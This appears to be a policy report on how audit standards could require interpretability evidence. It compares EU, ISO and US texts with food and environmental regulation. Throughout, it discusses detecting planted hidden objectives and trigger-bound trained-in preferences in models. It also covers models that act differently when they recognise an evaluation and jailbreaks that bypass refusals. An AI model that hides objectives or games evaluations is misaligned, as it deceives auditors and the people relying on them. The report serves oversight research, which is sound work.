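Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and that no flaw in the method undermines them. The refusal measurement on OLMo-3 lacked it, since it overstated the components' total contribution about threefold. But someone has to notice the flaw first. The glossary suggests demonstrating internal validity through methods such as large samples, significance tests, controls for confounding variables and repeated runs under different conditions. Most of these would have left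 the OLMo-3 error in place, and a larger sample would only have made the wrong number more precise.

The Code's most useful suggestion is to measure statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. An evaluator needs positive controls to estimate the power of a probe or a sparse autoencoder directly, so a drafter who wants to require them can cite the Code in support. However, the Code sets no minimum power and offers all its suggestions only as examples.

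The glossary also suggests using reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'" and legible to evaluators, which is the closest it comes to naming an interpretability method. This helps little in practice, because a legible trace may not be representative, and an evaluator can't tell whether it is by reading it.

External validity means that the results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". To show it, signatories might document the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how varied it is. This requirement is sensible when an analyst has trained a probe on short, obvious lies and now wants to use it on an agent that works for hours. But the definition compares two settings for the same model, so it does not cover whether a method that worked on model A also works on model B. The closest requirement is that methods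 be appropriate for the model, but it comes with no test for whether they are.

Reproducibility requires that evaluators can get consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions. This does almost nothing to reveal blind spots. For example, rerunning the original OLMo-3 analysis would have produced the same inflated total. A second team might have found the mistake by writing its own code from the model's specification, but the definition of reproducibility doesn't require that.

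#### The state of the art

The Code gives no figures for any of these qualities, but it requires signatories to carry out evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means whatever the providers of these models accept as working best at the time.

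This wording helps keep the requirement current as methods improve. If a signatory still relied on the original sparse autoencoder from 2024, the AI Office could ask why without waiting for an amendment to the Code. The wording is also neutral between methods. A signatory may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and the recitals encourage recognition for alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

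But being at the forefront is a relative standard, so "state of the art" can rule out an outdated interpretability method but can't establish that the current one is good enough. Suppose the best method anyone has for models like B finds a planted hidden objective in three cases out of ten. It is still the state of the art, even though an evaluator who uses it will miss the other seven. The definition also favours new methods over established ones, even though researchers have had less time to find the new ones' blind spots.

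Signatories do have to keep records that would help someone judge this. If they rely on a best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative process to show that they follow the Code, they must be able to tell the AI Office why they chose it. They must also keep a detailed description of the model's architecture. The AI Office could use both records to check whether the justification for a method accounts for, say, state-space layers, but the Code doesn't require this check.

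Signatories can also take error rates into account under another provision of the Code. Before deciding that a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for weaknesses in the assessment, and the Code's examples include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A method with no record of accuracy on similar models should therefore require a wider margin. Signatories choose the size of the margin and must justify it in their reports to the AI Office.

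#### Access to activations and gradients

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must have "adequate access to the model". This includes, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" (the raw scores the model gives each possible next token), written reasoning and other technical details. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators. Few official texts name activations and gradients, so this passage is useful to auditors who need access to them.

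How much access to activations the signatory must give evaluators depends on the words "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. An evaluator has a strong case for access if they plan to use activation patching, which requires activations, but no case if they plan to run a benchmark. However, the signatory has a large say in which evaluations take place, and therefore in whether anyone needs activations. It must also weigh the security risks of deeper access.

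After release, signatories must give some external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. This requirement does not cover activations or gradients. An outside team that wants to repeat an internal analysis on a released model would have to negotiate for them or work with a model whose weights are public.

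The Code is more specific about time and staff. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the period should reflect how new the method is. A team that first had to adapt a method to model B could reasonably ask for longer. Evaluators should have relevant qualifications, such as a PhD, three years' experience in the field, or a published evaluation method of their own. The Code has no equivalent list for the methods they use, so a well-qualified team could apply a method that nobody has tested on the model's architecture.

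A signatory can skip external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known differences, including in architecture, that someone could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

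This condition covers changes that make a model more dangerous, but it doesn't clearly cover changes that make a model harder to examine. If model A were the reference, the provider of model B could argue that adding state-space layers and experts does not itself make a model more dangerous. The provider may be right, but those additions could still keep the method that helped to clear model A from detecting problems in model B. A standard on interpretability evidence should treat such a change as a reason to test the method again, whether or not the provider expects the risk to rise.

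The recitals also allow signatories to rely on international standards where these cover the chapter's provisions. This provides a second route by which a future interpretability standard could enter EU practice, even before the high-risk rules take effect.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254

Drafters who want a text that names methods can consult TS 6254, which the two main international standards bodies published jointly in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers the explainability and interpretability of machine learning models and AI systems. It is a Technical Specification (TS), which ranks below a full International Standard. ISO uses this type of document when a subject is still developing or when experts are not yet ready to agree on a standard.

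The document's introduction describes it as a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches" that organisations can use to comply with regulations. The document uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for a property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which describe how the model generally works. The contents list groups methods under headings such as empirical analysis (which includes ablation, or removing parts of a system to see what changes), post hoc methods, and models that are interpretable by design.

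A drafter can borrow these definitions and use the list to check for methods the standard has overlooked. A clause on how generic a method is, another on evaluating the explainability component, and an annex on concerns and limitations are also relevant to blind spots. But the document's stated scope is to describe approaches and advise on where they apply, not to set a level that a method must reach. If a regulator required only "an explainability method from TS 6254", a developer could choose whichever listed method produced the most reassuring result.

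A provider that follows TS 6254 does not get the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. It could still cite TS 6254 in its AI Act documentation, because a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe its own solutions and list the other standards and technical specifications it used.

### United States

In the United States, state legislation has focused on published safety plans, incident reports and outside review. Illinois bill SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, would require independent audits. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the state senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the house passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. As of the last entry, dated 30 May, the governor had not signed it. The bill would take effect on 1 January 2027.

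Large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, would have to publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework would cover catastrophic risk assessment, third-party evaluations and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. An independent third party would carry out an annual audit, under rules on access, reporting, record-keeping and publication. The summary on LegiScan includes no interpretability method or performance level. An annual audit ensures that someone outside the company examines the evidence, but the auditor still needs a way to decide whether a null result from a probe is informative.

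California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, incorporate national and international standards, and use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far third parties were involved. As enacted, SB 53 did not require an annual independent audit or interpretability evidence. However, developers must explain how they use standards, so if a standard on interpretability evidence were published, outsiders could ask whether and how a developer applies it.

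Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with the people and organisations that check AI. SB 813, as introduced, would have allowed the state to designate private organisations to certify models, with some legal protection for developers whose models they certified. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Such rules can keep out unqualified or conflicted auditors, but they don't help a qualified auditor judge a particular method.

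### How the texts compare

TS 6254 is the only one of these texts that catalogues methods, and it leaves the choice among them to the reader. The Code has the most developed test of quality, but it states that test in words and sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate.

| Text | Status | Does it name an interpretability method? | Does it set a performance level? |
|---|---|---|---|
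| AI Act, Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Law; on paper, applies since August 2026 | No | No; explanations must be "clear and meaningful" |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 and glossary | Voluntary; published July 2025 | None required; reasoning traces appear as an example | In words only: validity, reproducibility and the state of the art |
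| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Guidance; published September 2025 | Yes, as options | No; it describes approaches |
| Illinois SB 315 (summary) | Passed by both houses in May 2026 | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Law; in effect since January 2026 | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills, as introduced in 2025 | No | No |

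## Naming a method or stating a required performance

Current laws and codes require no particular interpretability method and set no level that a method must reach, so the drafter of an audit standard has to decide which of these to supply. There are four main ways to write the requirement. For a standard on hidden objectives, with invented figures, they might look like this:

- **Prescribed method:** the auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and reviews its 500 most active features.
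- **Performance requirement:** the auditor may use any method that finds at least 80% of planted hidden objectives in models like the one under audit, and that wrongly reports one in at most 5% of models without any.
- **Process requirement:** the developer writes a plan for finding hidden objectives, follows it, keeps records and lets the auditor inspect them.
- **Reference method:** the auditor uses method R, or another method that somebody has shown to agree with R.

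| Requirement | Main cost | Who can check compliance | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed method | Little at first; more once the method is outdated | Anyone who can follow the procedure | Auditors follow every step on a model that the method can't read |
| Performance requirement | Building test models and running trials | A tester who keeps the right answers secret | Methods pass the test and miss the real problem |
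| Process requirement | The developer's staff time and skilled reviewers | An auditor who can tell a good plan from a bad one | Developers produce paperwork and little else |
| Reference method | Maintaining the reference and comparing each new method with it | Any laboratory that can run both methods | New methods inherit the reference's blind spots |

### Lessons from other regulated industries

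Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has written extensively about this choice, often with examples from food, chemicals and pollution. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Technology-based rules specify the equipment or procedure firms must use. Performance-based rules set a result and let firms decide how to reach it. Management-based rules, like the process requirement above, make firms plan how they will control a risk.

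The best choice depends on how much firms differ and how easily the regulator can measure results. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can find one good procedure and prescribe it. If results are easy to measure, it can set a performance level. The case for management-based rules is strongest when firms differ and results are hard to measure, as long as the regulator can make firms take the planning seriously.

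A procedure that suits a conventional transformer may be meaningless on a model with state-space and mixture-of-experts layers, and the developer may replace both models within a year. Whether testers can measure a method's performance depends on the claim it is meant to support. They can train hidden objectives into models and count how many a method finds, but they can't count the objectives that arose by accident and that every method missed.

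Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour management-based rules for AI. They argue that general-purpose models have so many uses that a regulator can't list every harmful output or write one test that covers every use. But they accept performance tests for narrow tasks. For example, they would still expect AI-assisted car brakes to pass the ordinary brake test. A method for finding hidden objectives also has one narrow task, so their objection applies much less to testing the method than to testing the whole model.

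Performance requirements have their own problems, and Coglianese's essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes four: conflict, fraud, "teaching to the test" and tunnel vision. Conflict is the least surprising, since a developer with a bad result has an incentive to argue that the test models were unlike its own. The example of fraud is Volkswagen, which evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years by using software that recognised the official test and cut emissions during it. This closely resembles a model behaving better when it recognises an evaluation.

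If a standard required the features of a sparse autoencoder to reach a certain interpretability score, even honest researchers would work to raise that score. Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can do about as well on some common summary scores as those trained on ordinary models. A method could therefore meet the requirement without finding anything the model had learned.

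Regulators with tunnel vision set a target for one goal and forget another. The first US standard for child-resistant packaging produced bottles that adults also struggled to open, so some people left them open. An audit standard that set only a detection rate would have a similar flaw, because a method that reported a hidden objective in every model would have a detection rate of 100%. A method can also pass every test on models with one architecture and still fail on a model with another. Similarly, regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average adult man, and air bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults.

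*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) advises regulators to compare performance requirements with the alternatives and to pay close attention to enforcement. It does not advise giving up performance requirements. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, tells agencies to estimate their own measurement costs and to consider large penalties where fraud is likely or costly. New Zealand's leaking houses show what can happen when nobody checks performance well. The country's building code of the early 1990s required results, such as keeping water out, and gave builders a lot of freedom over materials. Inspectors approved new kinds of cladding that later let water in, and thousands of homes rotted.

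Process requirements avoid the need for a single test. The best known is HACCP, the food industry's system of hazard analysis. Under the US rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe, a meat plant charts each stage of production, identifies the points where it can control a hazard, and sets a limit for each. It also decides how often to check those limits and what to do when a reading exceeds one. The plant doesn't need advance approval for the limits or equipment it chooses. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

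The developer of model B could handle blind spots similarly, by listing what could make each method fail on state-space layers or experts, choosing a check for each failure, and recording what it did when a check went wrong. An auditor could then rerun a small sample of the checks.

Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which management-based rules reduced toxic pollution and foodborne illness. They also warn that, without audits, firms may just "go through the motions". The rules can make this easy. Massachusetts required large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but according to Coglianese and Lazer, the law did not require them to follow or publish the plans.

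### Codex: numerical criteria and defining methods

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies, sets international food standards, such as a limit on a contaminant or a minimum fat content. Laboratories test foods against these standards. Codex sets numerical criteria for some of the tests and names a method for others.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Criteria Approaches for Methods Which Use a 'Sum of Components'* explains how to derive the criteria from the legal limit. Suppose a food may contain at most 1 milligram of a contaminant per kilogram. A laboratory may use any method that meets these conditions, among others:

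| Criterion | Meaning | Requirement at a limit of 1 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Detection limit | The smallest amount that the method can tell from none | At most 0.1 mg/kg, a tenth of the legal limit |
| Quantification limit | The smallest amount that it can measure reliably | At most 0.2 mg/kg, a fifth of the legal limit |
| Recovery | The share of a known amount that it reports | 80% to 110% |
| Reproducibility | The spread of results between laboratories | At most twice the predicted spread |

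The predicted spread comes from the Horwitz equation, an empirical rule based on many trials between laboratories:

predicted spread (%) = 2 × C^(−0.1505)

where C is the concentration as a fraction of the food's mass. At 1 mg/kg, C is one millionth and the predicted spread is 16%, so Codex allows up to 32%. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Appendix III. Amendments to the Procedural Manual*, assessors can use the equation to judge a new method's precision when there is no existing method to compare it with. Nobody has a similar equation for interpretability, because laboratories have not repeated the same measurements often enough to know what spread to expect.

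Two features of the criteria carry over better. Laboratories can measure recovery by adding a known amount of the contaminant to a sample, which is much like planting an objective in a test model. The required detection limit also depends on the decision the test has to support, so a method good enough for a limit of 1 mg/kg may be useless for one a hundred times lower. Codex relaxes some criteria where measurement is difficult, accepting recoveries from 40% to 120% at 1 µg/kg. The drafter of an interpretability standard has no legal limit to start from and must first decide how many hidden objectives an audit can acceptably miss.

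Numerical criteria don't work for every quantity. "Loss on drying", for example, is the weight that a sample loses when a laboratory dries it in a specified way. Changing the temperature or time changes the result, and there is no true value independent of the procedure. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods* classifies such procedures as Type I, or defining, methods. Codex normally lists only one Type I method for each food and property. When it does, it lists no reference or alternative approved methods, and the criteria approach doesn't apply.

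Most chemical measurements are of a quantity that exists independently of the method, such as the amount of copper in milk. For these, Codex can designate one reference method (Type II) for settling disputes and approve several alternatives (Type III). It expects all of them to lead to the same decision on whether a food complies. It classifies methods with too little validation data as tentative (Type IV).

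Some interpretability results are also defined by their method. For example, Anthropic's evaluation-awareness scores for Claude Mythos 5.2 depend on a particular investigator, judge and scale. Another judge might give different scores, and nobody could say which were correct. A standard could prescribe the whole procedure so that auditors can compare models on the same scale. But a hidden objective is more like copper, since the model either has one or doesn't. If a drafter defines "no hidden objective" by a method's score, the method can't be wrong under that definition, and the record won't show its blind spots.

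Codex's rules for choosing a reference method can help a drafter account for differences in model architecture. For measuring copper in infant formula, Codex prefers a method validated on infant formula to one validated on milk powder. It also prefers a method validated on both milk-based and soy-based formula to one validated on milk-based formula alone. The same amount of copper may be harder to measure in one food than in another. Similarly, a drafter should give more weight to a probe that has been tested on both transformers and state-space models than to one with an excellent record on transformers only.

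Nearly all interpretability methods would be tentative by Codex's definitions. They could still be used, because Codex can list a tentative method on its own when nothing better exists. Leprêtre (2026) reported in April that the Codex methods committee had given tentative status to a test for gamma oryzanol, a compound in crude rice bran oil. Under the Codex guidance, however, a method should not stay tentative indefinitely. An interpretability standard could adopt both rules, letting auditors report results from an immature method labeled as tentative while its developers collect the missing data.

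Codex methods are also easier to change when criteria set the requirement. At the committee's 44th session, according to Leprêtre, members removed two example methods for copper in milk fat products, while other examples met the numerical criteria. Replacing a defining method takes a proposal, a review and a timetable, because a new method changes the quantity being measured. Under the guidance, committees should therefore consider criteria before they recommend a specific method.

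### EPA: approval by comparison

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) names the methods it accepts but lets others prove that theirs is as good. Companies that discharge wastewater under a federal permit have to test it, and the regulation 40 CFR Part 136 lists the approved methods for each pollutant. A laboratory can apply to use a different method, either at particular facilities or nationwide, but must supply data comparing it with an approved one. EPA adds methods it approves for nationwide use to the regulation. Analysts can make smaller changes without applying if the chemistry and the measuring technique stay essentially the same and the results are at least as good.

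They can't make such changes for what the regulation calls method-defined analytes. One of these is "oil and grease", which means whatever a specified solvent extracts from the water. For years the solvent was a form of Freon, which damages the ozone layer, so in 1999 EPA approved a method that uses hexane. The two solvents don't extract exactly the same substances, so changing the solvent also changed what "oil and grease" meant in permits that limited it.

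A second regulation, 40 CFR Part 53, covers air monitors. For fine particles, the reference method draws air through a filter for 24 hours at a fixed rate, and a technician weighs the filter before and after. Many agencies prefer hourly readings from an automatic monitor. To get one approved as equivalent, the manufacturer runs three of its monitors beside three reference samplers, at sites in different regions and in different seasons, and fits a straight line to the paired results. The slope must be between 0.90 and 1.10, the intercept must be close enough to zero, and the correlation must be at least 0.93, or slightly higher if pollution levels varied a lot during the trial.

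Even this procedure can miss errors. A widely used optical monitor passed the required comparison and received equivalent status, but state and local agencies then found that it read higher than the reference samplers, and EPA later approved a correction. Agencies had used the monitor in more places and conditions than any trial could cover.

The air rules are a precedent because EPA had no perfect measurement either. Some particles evaporate from the filter, and the measured weight depends on temperature and humidity, so EPA defines accuracy for fine particles relative to the reference method. A drafter might hope to do the same for interpretability by declaring a respectable method the reference.

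### Whether interpretability has a trusted reference

EPA could choose the filter as its reference by convention because laboratories could reproduce its results and the health studies behind the air limits had also relied on filters. A high filter reading was therefore evidence of harmful air, even if the measured weight was slightly off. Interpretability methods lack comparable evidence. Nobody has followed hundreds of models for years to see whether those with worrying probe scores went on to do something dangerous.

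Choosing a reference method anyway could keep better methods out. Imagine 100 test models, each with a planted hidden objective. Reference method R finds 60 of the objectives. A new method finds 90, including 55 that R found. The two methods agree on only 60 models, the 55 where both find the objective and the 5 where both miss it. If the standard required 90% agreement with R, the better method would fail. A method with the same blind spots as R would agree on all 100 models and pass, despite missing 40 hidden objectives.

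In this example, the testers can tell which method is better only because they planted the objectives. These known answers serve as the reference, so the testers don't need R. They can instead set a performance requirement that any method must find a certain share of the planted objectives. A reference method is still useful for quantities that a procedure defines, such as a score for evaluation awareness, because the reference can't be wrong there.

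The performance requirement is therefore the best of the four options, but only for claims about properties that testers can plant in a test model, such as a secret trigger or a specific hidden objective. It is much less clear how they would plant a general tendency to seek power that resembles a natural one, or how they would know they had succeeded. For claims of that kind, a process requirement is the realistic alternative. Developers would have to say what they looked for, why they chose their methods and what could have made those methods fail, although this wouldn't show that the methods work.

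Prescribing a method works worst as the main requirement because models vary so much, but small prescribed steps can still help. Coglianese and Crum accept specific rules alongside management duties where the right response is obvious, such as making a chatbot give crisis line details when a user asks about self-harm. An audit standard could similarly require every auditor to run a positive control before reporting that a method found nothing. This rule would apply across different models and methods, from existing probes to methods not yet invented.

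### Neurons, learned directions and lock-in

A dispute among researchers in autumn 2026 over which parts of a model an analyst should examine shows how quickly a prescribed method can go out of date. One candidate is the neuron, a single unit inside an MLP block. Each neuron produces one number for each token, and the block adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The other candidates are learned directions, such as sparse autoencoder features, which an analyst has to find by training a second model or a classifier.

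In October 2023, Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Neurons often fired on several unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers responded by training sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. A drafter who consulted the best experts then could have written a rule requiring auditors to decompose activations into learned features.

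Three years later, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find one of the original examples of superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

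According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to mix concepts have grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone looking only at the finished neuron might see two unrelated jobs. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it.

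Other researchers have found similar results with different tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, and uses the neurons to trace circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

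Tigges, Kowal and colleagues supplied the technical evidence for Goodfire's position in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also gave a judge model short written descriptions of neurons, from which it predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

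Replies soon questioned how far this extends. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An auditor reading every neuron that mattered would therefore have about twenty times as many to read in the largest model as in the smallest.

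The reply also identifies a possible effect of architecture. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and including it raises the share of neurons the model keeps under their rule from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the Qwen model and expects that the result may differ there. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the findings apply to their unpublished architectures, but considers at least some transfer likely.

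If a standard had required learned features in 2023, auditors would now have to train a second model even where the first one's neurons were good enough. Switching the requirement to neurons in 2026 would be no wiser, because the new evidence is mostly a few months old and concerns MLP neurons, so it does not cover attention heads or the state-space layers of model B. Requiring one method can also slow the research needed to correct the rule, since audit firms would buy tools and train staff for that method, and developers would have less reason to fund work on others.

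Auditors can work before the dispute is settled. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with trained tools on specific tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. So the better choice depends on the task, and a performance requirement would let an auditor use classifiers for one claim and neurons for another.

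### Whether to mandate interpretability now

A regulator could require interpretability evidence in every audit, whether the standard names a method or states a required performance. The main argument for this is that behavioural tests are becoming less informative as models get better at recognising them. If Orgad and colleagues are right that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, audits of alignment would almost have to require it. A mandate would also give outside auditors a legal reason to ask for activations and create steady demand for better methods.

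Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shared much of this concern but opposed a mandate in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan for AI models and hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027. But he argued that the practice was too undeveloped for governments to require, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly.

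While the EU was drafting its Code of Practice, people made the related argument that the Code should set outcomes and that interpretability methods were not yet good enough to prescribe for reducing serious risks. A premature mandate could do harm as well as waste money. A developer could run a weak method, find nothing and present the result as legally recognised evidence of safety. Auditors, who have limited time, could also spend hours on a required but uninformative analysis instead of on behavioural tests that might find something.

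The objection that methods are immature is strongest against prescribing a particular method, and the neuron dispute supports it. As an objection to interpretability as a whole, it is weaker than it was in 2025. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, partly because the auditor can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. This evidence is useful, but they again tested models with planted flaws, and an outside auditor may not have the original model for comparison.

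Disclosure also has a weakness. If the developer of model B reports that it used a sparse autoencoder and found no hidden objective, readers don't learn whether the method could have found one. Any developer that relies on interpretability evidence should therefore show how often its method finds a known property in similar models. This at least partly answers Amodei's question about what a law should ask for, and a regulator can require it without forcing every developer to use interpretability.

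A regulator that wants to go further could require auditors to try to detect hidden objectives. However, there may be no method that reaches the required detection rate for model B. If release depended on meeting that rate, the regulator would have to block the model or lower the rate until some method passed. The regulator could instead use the rate to limit what the auditor may conclude. If the auditor's method found 30% of planted objectives and the required rate was higher, the auditor would report the 30% figure but could not write "no hidden objective found". The developer would then need other evidence of safety, such as behavioural tests, or tighter limits on how people can use the model.

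## Defining the claim the evidence must support

A requirement that a method find 80% of something is meaningless until the drafter has defined what that thing is, which model it might be in, and how large it has to be to matter. The drafter therefore has to define the claim before choosing the method, because a claim defined afterwards tends to be narrowed to what the method can test. For example, an auditor with good software for analysing attention may end up certifying only model B's few attention heads.

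Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer a question if someone could compute it exactly. A probe's estimand is how well a classifier can read a concept from the activations. A different estimand is how much the output changes when someone alters that concept. A study of "the refusal feature" might have measured either. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their experimental methods made them impossible to compare.

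Defining the claim first also stops anyone from later choosing a measure because it makes the results look good. In an invented example from Lan and colleagues, a model reads short patient descriptions and marks possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers use activation patching and report which components raise the probability of "urgent". Auditors then compute the gap between the model's scores for "urgent" and "not urgent". Several components that looked important barely affect the gap or move it in the wrong direction. The experiment was sound apart from the choice of measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing, where feasible. Doing so here would have settled the measure in advance.

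### A shopping adviser on two models

Suppose an online marketplace wants to launch an AI shopping adviser, and a regulator will allow it only if an auditor can support the claim that the developer has not trained the adviser to favour one company's products. The developer offers two versions. One runs on model A, the conventional transformer, and the other on model B, which has state-space layers and experts. Shoppers can't tell which one they are talking to.

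A vague version of the claim would be "the adviser gives unbiased recommendations". Nobody can test this, because a good adviser is biased towards cheap, reliable kettles. A testable version has five parts, shown here with invented figures:

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Property, which must be absent | A learned tendency to choose one company's product over an equivalent one because of who makes it, strong enough to move the first choice at least 10 percentage points from an even split |
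| Model version | Release 3.2, including its weights, tokenizer, system prompt and product search tool |
| Conditions of use | English-language chats of up to 20 turns about anything the marketplace sells, whether or not the chat looks like a test |
| Decision | Whether the marketplace may launch the adviser |
| Tolerable error | The method misses at most 10% of planted tendencies of this size and raises a false alarm on at most 5% of models without one |

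The testable version leaves out the developer's intent. A preference the adviser picked up from enthusiastic web reviews could look the same in its activations as one the developer paid for, and it would cost shoppers just as much. If the law punishes only deliberate favouritism, the auditor will also need training records. "Equivalent" also needs a definition. One option is to show the adviser two products with the same price, specifications, ratings and delivery time, then swap the company names.

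The model version has to include the system prompt as well as the weights, because one line in the prompt could make the adviser favour a company. In Lan and colleagues' step-by-step audit, the auditors pin the model checkpoint, tokenizer, random seeds, hardware, code version and evaluation data. For model B, the auditor should also record how many experts the router picks for each token.

A name-swap test would catch simple favouritism without any interpretability. The conditions of use make the claim difficult, because training might have tied the preference to a trigger, such as a shopper who mentions being in a hurry, and no test set covers every trigger. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, begins with a check that the requested measurement is defined for the case. The check passes if a planted change to a component could have produced a stable,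 observable difference under the traffic in question. An expert in model B that none of the auditor's chats reaches would fail.

How much error is tolerable depends on the decision the audit informs. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* rejects any universal accuracy threshold and recommends that the assessor justify the evidence against the severity of an error, who bears it, whether anyone can reverse it, and what alternatives exist. A shopper can return an overpriced kettle, but if the adviser recommended medicines, a regulator might tolerate far fewer misses, even if that meant more false alarms. The drafter should also set the false alarm rate for the whole audit, because an auditor who checks 200 suppliers separately, with a 5% false alarm rate for each, will accuse about ten of them on average even if the adviser favours none.

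The testable version does not mention attention heads or experts, so it applies to both models, even if the auditor needs different methods to support it.

### Presence and cause

An auditor might want to show that a property is present, that a mechanism causes a behaviour, or that a property is absent. Joshi and colleagues use a "causal ladder" to match claims to evidence. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one.

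Their worked example is refusal. An analyst labels prompts by whether the model refused and finds that a layer's activations predict the label. This shows that a classifier can read refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing those activations changes the refusal rate, the analyst can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not identify *the* refusal mechanism, and it may not hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's refusals). To explain a particular jailbreak, the analyst has to ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt, and the answer applies only to that run.

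For the shopping adviser, even the claim that a preference is present is easy to get wrong. A probe for "Company X" will probably score almost perfectly on both models because the company's name is in the chat. That score is evidence of information about the company, not of a preference for it. To show that the preference is present, the auditor could find chats in which swapping the company names reliably changes the recommendation. A probe could also support the claim if it had already distinguished models with planted preferences from models without them.

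Suppose the auditor finds favouritism in model A and suspects that a small set of components, S, causes it. Barez and colleagues propose three scores for this kind of claim. Let M be the average strength of the behaviour over a set of prompts:

necessity = 1 − M(S switched off) / M(original)

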